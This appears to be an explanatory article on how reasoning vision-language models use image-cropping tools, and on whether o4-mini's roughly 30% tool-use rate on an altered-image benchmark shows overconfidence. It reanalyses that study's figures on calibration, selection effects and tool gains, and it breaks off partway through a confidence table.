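# How often reasoning models use image tools when they need to look closer, and what this says about their calibration

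## How models inspect images with tools, and what calibration means

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many current ones are also reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since 2025, a growing number of them can pause during those steps to examine the image with code. The model writes a few lines of Python, and a sandbox (an isolated computer) runs them and returns an enlarged part of the image or a measurement of something in it.

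Usually nobody tells a model to use image tools, and models differ widely in how often they use them. o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, used its image tools on about 30% of questions about altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs. The rate may be low because the model is overconfident and doesn't check answers it is already confident in, but a low rate can also have other causes. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these models take in an image, and a definition of overconfidence precise enough to test.

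### From pixels to tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a long list of numbers. Images have to be converted into the same form. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba does this. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, a small network compresses them, and a language model processes the result alongside the text. *ResVision* (2026) describes the steps in Qwen3.8, a later model in the family. The encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers. A series of layers then passes information between the squares, and the small network merges each two-by-two block of squares into one token. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels, whether that area contains fine print or blank wall.

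Vendors also cap the number of tokens per image. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision*, o4-mini was limited to 1,536 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, with no side longer than 2,048 pixels. An image 1,152 pixels square needs 36 × 36 = 1,296 patches, so the model received it at full size. A photo of 1,800 by 2,400 pixels needs 57 × 75 = 4,275, so the service shrank it to 1,056 by 1,408 before the model received it. Newer limits are higher. Anthropic's *Vision* lists a limit of 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels, for recent Claude models, and 1,568 for older ones. Gemini 3 and 4 use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at most, according to Google's *Media resolution*. GPT-6 Astra keeps nearly every image at full size by default, but OpenAI rejects any that would need more than 30,000 patches.

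Small details lose pixels when the service shrinks the image, and they get few tokens even when it does not. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, give the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photo of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. The car is only about 6 pixels wide when the image reaches Claude. They also tested reading with printed codes on gray backgrounds of different sizes. On a background 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, the capitals had to be 12 pixels tall for it to read half. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which one target on a very large sheet spans 0.40 of a token.

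Models may well find the right place in an image and still fail to read it. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), an early study of the problem, found that models attended to the right region even when they answered wrongly. In one example, a model read "ama" where the picture had "moma", and cropping helped. The researchers also varied the size of objects and showed that small size itself lowers accuracy.

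### What a second look adds

Cropping and enlarging a region of an image can restore pixels that the first look lost, but it also spreads the same pixels over more tokens and removes the surroundings. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects. They collected 2,753 wrong answers that a zoom corrected, from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and then varied only the second look. Enlarging the pixels the model had already received, without adding detail, corrected 47% to 73% of the errors even when the first look had only one-seventeenth of the original's pixels. Doing the same to a random region corrected 1% to 3%. New pixels were necessary for 23% to 50% of the corrections when the first look had one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, and for 12% to 23% when it had a quarter.

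Zooming can help even when an image fits within the token cap. When the two Qwen models in the study received images at full resolution, so that zooming could not add any pixels, it still raised their accuracy by 11 to 15 points on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photos. These figures somewhat overstate the gain to expect in practice, because Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region, which a model would normally have to find itself. Zooming also hurt performance on between 3 and 53 questions in each combination of model, benchmark and resolution.

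### The tool loop

*Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025), from Anthropic's collection of code examples, shows a complete run. The question is which of two product lines is higher in month 48 on a line chart of 1,325 by 777 pixels. At that point the lines are about 8 pixels apart, less than a third of the width of one patch, and they cross nearby.

The chart, the question and a description of the tool enter the model's context (everything it can draw on while it writes). The model begins its answer, then writes a tool call that gives the corners of a rectangle around the crossing. Generation stops there. Software outside the model cuts that rectangle out of the original file, enlarges it as far as the token limits allow, and sends it back. The crop goes through the vision encoder like any other image, and its tokens go at the end of the context.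 In this run, the model then called the tool again for a tighter crop of 50 by 50 pixels before answering.

The sequence is the same with a code-execution tool, except that the model writes the cropping script itself. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a version in which the sandbox receives a copy of every file in the user's message, and the model can crop, zoom, rotate or read individual pixel values. If a script fails, the model can rewrite it and try again. Reading pixel values matters for questions about length or color because the result can be a number, which need not pass through the vision encoder.

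On the chart question, Claude Fable 5 was wrong in 36 of 40 runs without the zoom tool, usually confidently describing a crossing that had not happened yet. With the tool, it was right in all 40 runs. One question is weak evidence, but Yasser and Abrams also report runs from July 2026 on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 questions about dense charts. There, the tool raised the same model's accuracy from 29% to 73%, while the average cost per question rose about twelvefold. A crop helps only if the model can read it. Claude Sonnet 5, with the same tool, got the crossing right in one of ten attempts.

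OpenAI brought the loop into wide use on April 16, 2025, when it launched o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how the models crop, zoom and rotate a user's picture within their chain of thought, and reports 95.7% accuracy on V\*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* reported that the models had learned when to use tools, as well as how, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that score well. OpenAI listed redundant tool calls and basic perception errors among the models' limitations. It has since removed both models from ChatGPT and deprecated them in its API. In Google's version of the loop, Gemini 3 Flash zooms unprompted but carries out other operations on request.

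Whether a model has image tools depends on where it is used. ChatGPT supplied o3 and o4-mini with them from launch day. In the API, developers have to list Code Interpreter in the request, and that option was added only the following month, according to OpenAI's *New tools and features in the Responses API* and its *Dev Digest* for May. A plain API call to o4-mini therefore tested a model that could not zoom. In such a test, the tool-use rate, the share of questions on which a model makes at least one tool call, is zero regardless of the model's judgement. Developers can also require a call, which makes the rate 100%. The rate is evidence of how the model decides only when the tool is available and optional.

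### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence, about 95 of them will be correct. If only 20 were correct, the model would be overconfident on those questions by 75 percentage points. An underconfident model is right more often than its confidence implies.

Good calibration overall can hide bad calibration on one kind of question. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about pictures, always with 90% confidence. It gets 873 of 900 right on ordinary pictures and 27 of 100 right on altered ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but on the altered pictures it is overconfident by 63 percentage points. Anyone who describes a model as overconfident therefore needs to specify on which questions.

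Measuring calibration also requires a way to measure confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists three: asking the model for a number, sampling many answers to see how far they agree, and training a separate estimator. It distinguishes confidence, which applies to one answer, from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all possible answers, and it bases decisions about tools on uncertainty. The two nearly coincide for a question such as how many legs an animal has, since 95% confidence in one number leaves 5% for all the others.

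Models from different vendors differ in how confidently they answer when a detail is too small to make out. Vohra and Xu asked models from several companies 601 questions about small objects, with "not enough detail to tell" as one of the options. When the detail was lost, Claude and Gemini models both chose that option about half the time, but Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude models. Claude's unsure replies were therefore a usable signal for when to cut the photo into tiles. Tiling only after an unsure reply came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always tiling and used 62% to 70% as many image tokens. With Gemini, the same rule would miss most of the confident errors.

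Hu and colleagues argue that miscalibration harms tool use, among other things, because an overconfident model neglects tools it needs and an underconfident one calls them for tasks it could do without them. Their examples of neglect are questions about current events and exact arithmetic. It is reasonable to extend the argument to images, but that needs separate evidence.

### When a call is worth its cost

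Let p₀ be the probability that a model answers a given question correctly without the tool, and p₁ the probability with it. The difference, p₁ − p₀, is the tool gain. A call also costs something in time, tokens and money. If c is that cost in points of accuracy, the model should call the tool when

p₁ − p₀ > c.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, develop this rule for text models with a search engine or a calculator. They add that the gain cannot exceed the room for improvement, 1 − p₀, so a model that is certain to be right has nothing to gain.

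A model might be right 20% of the time without the tool and 50% with it, a true gain of 30 points. If it is 95% confident in its unaided answer, however, it will estimate that even a perfect tool could add only 5 points. When the penalty for a call is 6 points, it then skips the call under the rule, losing 30 points of accuracy to avoid a 6-point penalty. If it expects the tool to raise its accuracy only to 97%, the estimated gain is 2 points, and a penalty of 3 is enough to rule out the call.

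The rule is a standard for judging a model's behavior, and it doesn't assume that the model carries out this calculation. A model can fall short of the standard even if its confidence in its unaided answers is perfectly calibrated. For example, it may correctly estimate its unaided accuracy at 20% but wrongly expect the tool to raise it only to 25%. If a call must add more than 6 points to be worth making, the model will skip it because it underestimates the tool. This kind of error may be harder to fix than misplaced confidence. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on models' internal states, and these predicted fairly well whether a model needed help, but not whether the tool would provide it.

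A model may also fail to act on an internal signal that it needs a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied four small text models. When the models failed to call a tool they needed, the researchers could often still detect from their internal states that the question was beyond them. Most of the mismatch between needing a tool and calling one arose in the step from internal signal to tool call. If the same is true of image tools, some skipped zooms are not due to overconfidence.

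Researchers can measure the gain from a tool by giving the model the same questions with and without it. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) computes this difference for every training question and uses it as a "Tool Benefit Score". Its rationale is that many visual problems need no tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare accuracy with and without the tool available, then split the difference into wrong answers that become right and right answers that become wrong. They divide each group again by whether the model called the tool, because the tool's description is part of the input and can change answers even when the model makes no call.

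Comparing a model's accuracy on questions where it used its tools with its accuracy on the rest can mislead because of a selection effect, since the model chose when to use them. If it saves its tools for hard questions, it might score 50% on those and 80% on the rest. The tools would then look harmful even though they raised accuracy on the hard questions from 20% to 50%.

### Why a rate alone does not measure calibration

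In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 need the tool. Model A calls it on 30 of those 40. Model B also calls it on 30 questions, but picks them at random from all 100, so about 12 of its calls are on questions that need the tool.

| | Tool-use rate | Needed calls made | Needed calls skipped (under-use) | Needless calls (over-use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 30% | 12 | 28 | 18 |

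If every needed call raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 50%, and the other calls change nothing, Model A gains 9 correct answers and Model B gains between 3 and 4, even though both call the tool at the same rate. Whether that rate of 30% is too low depends on how many questions need the tool. Here 40% do, so it is too low, but if only 10 questions needed the tool, it would be three times too high. *Beacon* (2026), a study of visual agents, therefore gives separate scores for avoiding unnecessary calls and for making calls where reasoning without tools tends to fail.

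Cheng and colleagues gave text models 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator, and counted a call as needed if the model had failed the problem at least once in ten attempts without the calculator. Qwen3-4B called the calculator on 18% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 19%. About 34% of Qwen's calls were needed, against 56% of Llama's. This difference doesn't show that Llama was better at judging when to call, because Llama needed help on 41% of the problems and Qwen on only 21%. Even if both models had called at random, a higher share of Llama's calls would have been needed. Llama also didn't call the calculator on 74% of the problems where it needed help, against 70% for Qwen.

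A model can use a tool at close to the ideal rate and still not benefit from it. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to describe people and things that had come up in real chat logs, with web search as an option. It searched on 32% of the items and scored 0.85, the same as without search. Searching on every item gave 0.86. Searching only where it helped would have meant searching on 39% of the items and scoring 0.94. Some of the gap to 0.94 is probably luck, since the ideal policy picks the better of two finished answers and GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run.

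## o4-mini in ChatGPT: tools used on 30% of altered-image questions

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues put 928 questions to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could crop, enlarge and measure the pictures with Python, and recorded whether it did so. Averaged over seven kinds of picture, the model used a tool on 29.66% of the questions. They list June 18, 2025 as the date they accessed the model, two months after its launch.

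Vo and colleagues attribute the low rate of tool use to o4-mini's overconfidence in memorized knowledge. They also conclude that the tools worked very well when o4-mini used them, and that using them so rarely therefore lowered its accuracy. Their own figures support this second conclusion much less than the headline numbers suggest.

### Pictures that contradict a familiar fact

The benchmark, VLMBias, consists mostly of counterfactual images, which show a familiar thing with one detail changed. A model that answers from memory gets them wrong. There are seven tasks:

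| Task | What the researchers changed | Example of the right answer | Questions at the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg to a bird or mammal | A chicken has 3 legs, not 2 | 182 |
| Logos | Added elements to the logo on a car or shoe | Audi has 5 rings, not 4 | 138 |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | The US flag has 14 stripes, not 13 | 80 |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece in the starting position | The board has 31 pieces, not 32 | 96 |
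| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | A Sudoku has 10 rows, not 9 | 56 |
| Optical illusions | Made equal lines or circles unequal, in half of the images | The two circles are not equal | 264 |
| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern | The cell has 2 circles, not 3 | 112 |

For the animals, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then added a leg in the middle of its body. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make the altered logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes or a Mercedes star with four points. In early tests, o4-mini could count the four Adidas stripes correctly on a plain white background, so the researchers made the task harder by showing the logos where people usually see them, on cars and athletes' shoes.

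Code generated the images for the other five tasks. The chess tasks cover Western chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess), and the game boards also include Go.

Two of the tasks do not quite fit the description "altered pictures of familiar things". Half of the optical illusions are unaltered originals, in which the two lines or circles really are equal. The patterned grids are new designs that no model could have memorized. In each grid, the number of dots or tally marks rises steadily from the edge toward the center, except in one cell. A wrong answer on a grid may come from the pattern in the surrounding cells rather than from anything the model learned in training.

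Each picture comes with two neutrally worded questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." Each picture also comes in three sizes, with a longest side of 384, 768 or 1,152 pixels, for a total of 1,392 images.

The two measures are accuracy, the share of right answers, and the bias rate, the share of answers that match the expected wrong answer, such as two legs for the three-legged chicken. An answer of four legs would be wrong but would not count as biased. On the illusion questions, the only possible answers are yes and no, so every wrong answer counts as biased.

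Without tools, o4-mini answered 20.25% of the questions correctly across all three sizes and gave the biased answer to 73.66%, with each of the seven tasks weighted equally. Its accuracy was the highest among the first five models that Vo and colleagues tested, which averaged 17.05%. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of 66 unaltered pictures, so they knew the familiar versions.

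People can easily see the changes. In an online study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 93.75% of the time. Even those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right half the time. On the same task, o4-mini without tools was right on 0.18% of the questions, or 1 in 546.

### The comparison between the API and ChatGPT

Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini in OpenAI's API, at medium reasoning effort and without tools, with o4-mini on the ChatGPT website, where it had Python. They automated the website with Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. ChatGPT's message limits made a full run impractical, so they used only the images at 1,152 pixels. This gave them 928 questions, two for each of 464 images.

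The data on tool use comes from conversations downloaded with OpenAI's data export feature. The export is a structured text file in which a tag marks tool messages. This is better evidence than the model's own account of what it did, but the tag shows only that a tool ran, so even a crop of the wrong region counts as tool use.

Pictures of this size fit within o4-mini's API limits, so if ChatGPT applied the same limits, a crop could enlarge details but not recover lost pixels.

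### How often the model used a tool

Multiplying each task's tool-use rate by its number of questions gives the number of questions on which o4-mini called a tool. The two right-hand columns show its accuracy and bias rate on those questions.

| Task | Tool-use rate | Questions with a call | Accuracy with a call | Bias rate with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 39.56% | 72 | 8.33% | 79.17% |
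| Logos | 10.87% | 15 | 68.75% | 18.75% |
| Flags | 38.75% | 31 | 60.00% | 36.00% |
| Chess pieces | 37.50% | 36 | 75.00% | 25.00% |
| Game boards | 26.79% | 15 | 53.33% | 13.33% |
| Optical illusions | 6.82% | 18 | 76.47% | 23.53% |
| Patterned grids | 47.32% | 53 | 19.23% | 50.00% |
| Task mean | 29.66% | 240 in total | 51.59% | 35.11% |

The 240 calls amount to 26% of the 928 questions. The reported 29.66% is higher because it averages the seven tasks equally, so the illusions count for only one-seventh of it even though they make up 28% of the questions. Without the illusions, the model used a tool on 222 of 664 questions, or 33%. "About 30%" is therefore a fair summary, but game boards, at 27%, were the only task with a rate close to it.

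The model also spent less time on the tasks where it rarely used tools. It took 2.3 seconds on average for an illusion and 5.5 for a logo, compared with 16.6 for a chess position. Part of this difference comes from the tool calls themselves, because running code takes time.

The rate looks low on two tasks where a tool could have helped. One is the logo task. A car's logo fills a small part of the picture, and the tool is meant for zooming in on small objects. Without tools, o4-mini got none of the 270 car-logo questions right across the three sizes, compared with 28% of the shoe-logo questions. Of the 138 logo questions in the ChatGPT run, 90 were about cars. Even if all 15 tool calls were on those, the model answered at least 75 of them without looking closer.

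On the illusion questions, a short script could measure two lines and compare their lengths, but the model called any tool on only 18 of 264 questions. Its unaided answers barely distinguished equal from unequal. Across all sizes, it was right on 90% of the originals and 12% of the altered versions, as you would expect if it nearly always answered "yes".

The model used tools most often on the patterned grids, at 47% of questions, but it was right on only 19% of the questions where it used one. It also called tools frequently on the animals and was still often wrong. These two tasks account for 125 of the 240 calls. Using tools more often would therefore not have been enough, at least on these tasks.

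### Why the tools look more effective than they were

Vo and colleagues write that "tools are highly effective when used". They base this on the model's accuracy, which was 51.59% on questions where it called a tool and 25.08% on all questions in ChatGPT, a difference of 26.51 points. The bias rate was also 33.81 points lower on the questions with a call.

Part of that gap comes from the averaging. The task mean gives the 15 or so calls on logos as much weight as the 72 on animals, where tools helped least. If every call counts equally, the model was right on about 90 of 233 calls, or 39%, compared with about 28% of all questions. (The reported accuracies imply 233 calls, while the tool-use rates imply 240.) This pooled comparison is also flawed, because the illusions, where guessing gives 50%, contribute many questions but few calls. Without the illusions, the model was right on 36% of questions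 with a call and 18% overall.

A more serious problem is the selection effect, since o4-mini chose when to call a tool. If it tended to call tools on questions it would have answered correctly anyway, the tools would look more helpful than they were.

The API run helps check for this because it gives the accuracy on each task when no tools were available. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, gives the model's accuracy in ChatGPT on the questions where it made no tool call.

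| Task | API without tools | ChatGPT, all questions | ChatGPT, questions without a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.0% | 3.30% | 0% |
| Logos | 13.24% | 15.63% | about 9% |
| Flags | 18.75% | 21.57% | below 5% |
| Chess pieces | 53.12% | 51.04% | 37% |
| Game boards | 5.36% | 14.06% | about 0% |
| Optical illusions | 50.38% | 52.08% | about 50% |
| Patterned grids | 21.43% | 17.86% | about 17% |
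| Task mean | 23.18% | 25.08% | |

On five of the seven tasks, o4-mini was less accurate on the questions it answered without tools in ChatGPT than it was in the API. The two accuracies should have been about the same if the model had called tools on a random selection of questions and ChatGPT and the API otherwise behaved alike. Either the questions it answered without tools were harder than average, or it did worse in ChatGPT for some other reason. In both cases, the gap of 26.51 points does not measure what the tools added.

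The chess positions show the problem most clearly. In ChatGPT, o4-mini answered 49 of the 96 questions correctly, compared with 51 in the API run without any tools. The ChatGPT total was no higher even though o4-mini was right much more often when it called a tool (27 of 36 questions, or 75%) than when it didn't (22 of 60, or 37%).

If the tools had raised accuracy on a typical set of 36 chess questions from 53% to 75%, and the model had done as well as before on the rest, it would have given about 8 more right answers than in the API, for a total of 59. The actual total was 49, which is close to what one would expect if the tools changed nothing and the model called them mainly on positions it could already count. For instance, o4-mini may sometimes have noticed a gap in a row of pieces and checked it with a crop, but would have been right without the check.

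The tools may still have helped on chess, because something else about ChatGPT could have lowered the model's accuracy and the tools could have made up for the loss. Comparing these results with the API's answers on the same 36 questions would help settle this, but Vo and colleagues report only task totals for the API run.

On the illusions, o4-mini's reported accuracy when it called a tool was 76.47%, which corresponds to 13 right answers out of 17. Without tools, it gets 90% of the originals and 12% of the altered versions right, so it would also get about 13 right on a set of 14 originals and 3 altered versions. The number of originals among the 17 is not public, so the reported accuracy is weak evidence about whether measuring the lines helped.

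### Where the tools did seem to help

The animal questions are the best evidence that using a tool made a difference. The API run got none of the 182 questions at this size right. In ChatGPT, the model got 6 right out of the 72 on which it used a tool, and none of the other 110. The selection effect is a poor explanation here, because the model got hardly any questions right without tools. If the 6 right answers had been spread at random over the 182 questions, the chance of all 6 being among those 72 would be about 0.3%.

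Even so, the benefit was small. The model was wrong on 66 of the 72 questions where it used a tool, and on 57 of those it gave the animal's usual number of legs. If it had used tools on all 182 questions with the same success rate, it would have been right on about 15, or 8%. So the low tool-use rate explains only a small part of its failure to count legs.

In one example from the paper, the model cropped the picture to an animal's legs and correctly counted five. In another, it cropped a picture of a five-legged cow so that only the front legs remained, then concluded that all four legs were visible. The tool ran without error in the second case, but the crop removed legs the model needed to count. A tag in an export file does not distinguish between the two runs.

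The game board results also suggest that tools helped, though the evidence is weak because the model called a tool on only 15 questions. It got 8 of those right, which were essentially all of its right answers on this task. The API run got 3 of 56 right. Tools plausibly suited this task better than they suited photographs of animals, because a Sudoku with an added row still has a regular structure of lines that code can count.

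On the grids, o4-mini was about as accurate with a tool call (19%) as without one (17%), and its overall accuracy was 3.57 points lower than in the API. Half of its answers after a tool call still matched the count that the surrounding cells suggested. To answer a question about cell C3, the model first has to find that cell, and cropping a neighboring one instead would produce an answer that counts as biased.

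Another experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests how much the surroundings matter. They removed or changed the background of every picture themselves, for example by isolating an animal's legs, and asked the questions again without tools. The accuracy of o4-mini rose from 20.25% to 32.54%, and its bias rate fell from 73.66% to 28.47%. Bias fell almost four times as much as accuracy rose, so the model often stopped giving the familiar answer but still miscounted. Letting the model choose its own crop would probably do no better on average, although enlarging the crop could help in a way this experiment did not test.

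Vo and colleagues also report that accuracy in ChatGPT rose steadily with the time o4-mini took, and interpret this as a benefit of using tools for longer. But their analysis covers 928 questions, so it includes the roughly 690 that the model answered without a tool. The model also took longest on the chess positions, which were among the tasks it did best on, so differences between tasks could produce some of the trend even if extra time with a tool had no effect.

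### Two figures for the overall gain

The difference between the two complete runs is a better guide than the comparison within ChatGPT, which the model's choices distort. Vo and colleagues report this difference as both 1.9 and 4.83 points because they subtract different API results from the same ChatGPT accuracy of 25.08%.

The API accuracy of o4-mini rose with image size, from 17.27% at 384 pixels to 20.30% at 768 and 23.18% at 1,152, for an average of 20.25%. The 4.83-point gain in ChatGPT is relative to this average, so it compares large images in ChatGPT with a mixture of sizes in the API. The fair comparison is with the API result at 1,152 pixels, which gives a gain of 1.9 points. The other 2.93 points come from the larger images.

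The paper's figures for the bias rate are also inconsistent. At 1,152 pixels, the rate fell 2.11 points, from 71.03% in the API to 68.92% in ChatGPT. The text of the paper also gives a drop of 3.49 points from 72.41%, but that starting rate matches neither the API rate at this size nor the average of 73.66% over all sizes.

A gain of 1.9 points could be due to chance. Vo and colleagues repeated the API test of o4-mini five times and reported a mean accuracy of 19.54%, plus or minus 0.68 points. If 0.68 points is the standard deviation for runs on the full set of images, accuracy on one-third of them would typically vary by about 1.2 points, and the difference between two such runs would typically vary by about 1.7 points, which is almost as large as the observed gain.

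If the gain is real and comes only from the questions on which the model used a tool, then tools raised accuracy on those questions by about 6 points on average (1.9 divided by the tool-use rate of 29.66%). Counting questions instead of averaging over tasks gives the same result, since ChatGPT got about 15 more answers right than the API and used tools on 240 questions. This gain is less than a quarter of the 26.51 points in the paper. It also varies widely by task, from a clear improvement on game boards to a slight loss on the grids.

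This estimate assumes that tools are the only relevant difference between ChatGPT and the API, which is doubtful. ChatGPT adds its own instructions to each conversation, and OpenAI may have set a different reasoning effort there than the medium setting used in the API. The website may also process images differently, and the tool's description alone may have changed some answers. Any of these could have raised or lowered accuracy by a few points. A cleaner experiment would have used the API for both runs, with tools on in only one, which had been possible since May 2025.

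### Small numbers and mismatched counts

The accuracy figures for individual tasks rest on very few questions. The model answered 11 of the 16 logo questions correctly (68.75%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 86%. For the game boards, the interval is about 30% to 75%. The true uncertainty is greater, because each picture appears in two questions and the model's answers to them are unlikely to be independent.

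Some of the published tool-use rates and accuracy figures also imply different numbers of questions. For logos, the tool-use rate of 10.87% means 15 calls out of 138 questions, but the accuracy of 68.75% means 11 right answers out of 16. The accuracy figures imply 17 calls on illusions instead of 18, and 52 on grids instead of 53.

The mismatch is largest for the flags, where the tool-use rate implies 31 calls but the accuracy figure implies 25. If the model had answered 60% of 31 questions correctly, it would have had 18 or 19 right answers with tools alone, more than the 17 it had on all 80 flag questions. The numbers fit with 25 calls, but only if the researchers left some calls out. For the game boards, the published difference between ChatGPT and the API is 10.49 points, but the two accuracies differ by only 8.70 points.

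These discrepancies hardly affect the tool-use rate, which stays between 25% and 26% of all questions with either set of counts. They matter more for the accuracy figures with and without a tool call, especially on flags. The argument about selection relies mostly on the chess and animal figures, which are consistent throughout.

### Newer models on the same pictures

By 2026, some models did far better on this benchmark. The first newer models that Vo and colleagues added were from 2025. GPT-5 scored 30.72% without tools, and xAI's Grok-4 scored only 17.71%. GPT-5 improved most on the chess pieces, where it got 85% right, but it still got fewer than 5% of the animal questions right.

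ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports results for its own models and several competitors. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) lists 62.0% for Seed1.8, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 30.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21.7% for GPT-5.1. The company marks the scores for which its model could use a crop tool, and Seed1.8's 62.0% is not marked. In ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, a results page for the next generation, Seed2.0 Pro scores 77.4%, GPT-5.2 scores 28% and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 21.4%. After an update at the end of April 2026, ByteDance Seed lists 80.6% for Seed2.0 Lite, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 66.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 42.8% for GPT-5.4.

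These scores are not directly comparable with those of Vo and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scores 24.3% in ByteDance's table and 16.02% in theirs, probably because they ran the test or averaged the results differently. But the gaps between models within ByteDance's tables are too large to be explained by such differences in method. A high score on a benchmark that has been public since 2025 may also reflect training on similar pictures, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a model looks more carefully at images in general.

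Other tests with altered pictures find the same kind of error, at least in models from 2025. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on unaltered pictures but only 15.1% on altered ones, where it gave the familiar answer 84.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 19.5% correctly on the altered counting pictures. GPT-5 did much better on altered industrial images, with 85.1% correct. *CounterCount* (2026) runs this kind of test on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, using 554 pairs of original and altered pictures.

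ByteDance publishes no tool-use rates for VLMBias, so its tables don't show whether newer models call tools more often on these pictures than o4-mini did. But a low rate would mean something different for a more accurate model. Without tools, o4-mini got about 77% of the questions wrong at 1,152 pixels, so a good tool could have corrected many answers. A model that is right 80.6% of the time can gain at most 19.4 points, and it wouldn't need a closer look at most of these pictures.

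## Whether overconfidence explains o4-mini's low tool use

According to Vo and colleagues, "overconfidence in memorized knowledge prevents recognition of when visual reasoning is needed", and this is why o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of the questions. Their explanation depends on four premises:

1. The questions needed a closer look.
2. The model was confident without one.
3. Its confidence was unwarranted.
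4. Its confidence caused it to skip the tool.

The paper's other experiments, nearly all run without tools, are strong evidence that o4-mini was confident and usually wrong. They are weaker evidence that cropping the image would have helped, and they provide almost no evidence about whether confidence kept the model from using its tools.

### Whether the pictures needed a closer look

Without tools, o4-mini got about 80% of the questions wrong, so it needed some kind of help, but it may not have needed a better view of the picture. Vo and colleagues tested whether the first look already contains the necessary information. They used LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model that joins a vision encoder to a language model with 0.5 billion parameters.

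They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs and recorded the model's internal features at three points as it processed each picture. At each point they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features, to predict whether the mammal had four legs or five. They trained the probes on 5,598 of the pictures and tested them on 696 others, then repeated the experiment with drawings of four or five plain rectangles.

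| Source of the answer | Accuracy on animals | Accuracy on rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The full model's own answer | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The full model did no better than guessing on the animals because it answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this information with memorized knowledge.

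The rectangle results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The model had no familiar fact about rectangles to recall, yet its answers were 34 points less accurate than the probe on the encoder's output, compared with 46 points for the animals. Much of the gap may therefore come from a very small language model being bad at counting. The probe may also have had an easier task than counting legs. In the main benchmark, an image editor added the extra leg to a finished picture. If the researchers made these pictures the same way, the probe could have learned to recognize traces of the editing.

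It is also uncertain how far the result applies to o4-mini, whose internal features are not public. Larger images helped o4-mini somewhat, but the average gain from the smallest size to the largest was only 2.85 points across the five models in the main test, so missing pixels were not the main problem for most of them.

A crop can also help by removing background that suggests the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, the five models' average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, though o4-mini gained the least.

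A model can look at the right part of an image and still answer incorrectly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended strongly to all five rings of an altered Audi logo but answered "4". In another test, the five models had to say whether an original animal and its altered version, shown side by side, had the same number of legs. The right answer was always no, but o4-mini gave it for only 15.38% of the pairs.

Three open models trained to point at things by giving coordinates provide the best evidence that a different way of looking helps. Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B averaged 36.02% on the benchmark, about twice the average of the five commercial models. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters and always pointed when counting, answered 74.36% of the animal questions correctly, compared with 0.18% for o4-mini without tools. Pointing did not help everywhere, since Moondream answered only 1.79%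 of the game-board questions correctly and none of the patterned-grid questions.

These results support the premise that a closer look was needed, if that means locating each leg or stripe separately. They do not show that o4-mini's own tools would have let it do so. When it used them on the animal questions, it was right only 8% of the time.

### How confident o4-mini was, and how often it was right

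Vo and colleagues ran the benchmark five times with o4-mini and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. After each answer, they asked the model how confident it was.

| | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
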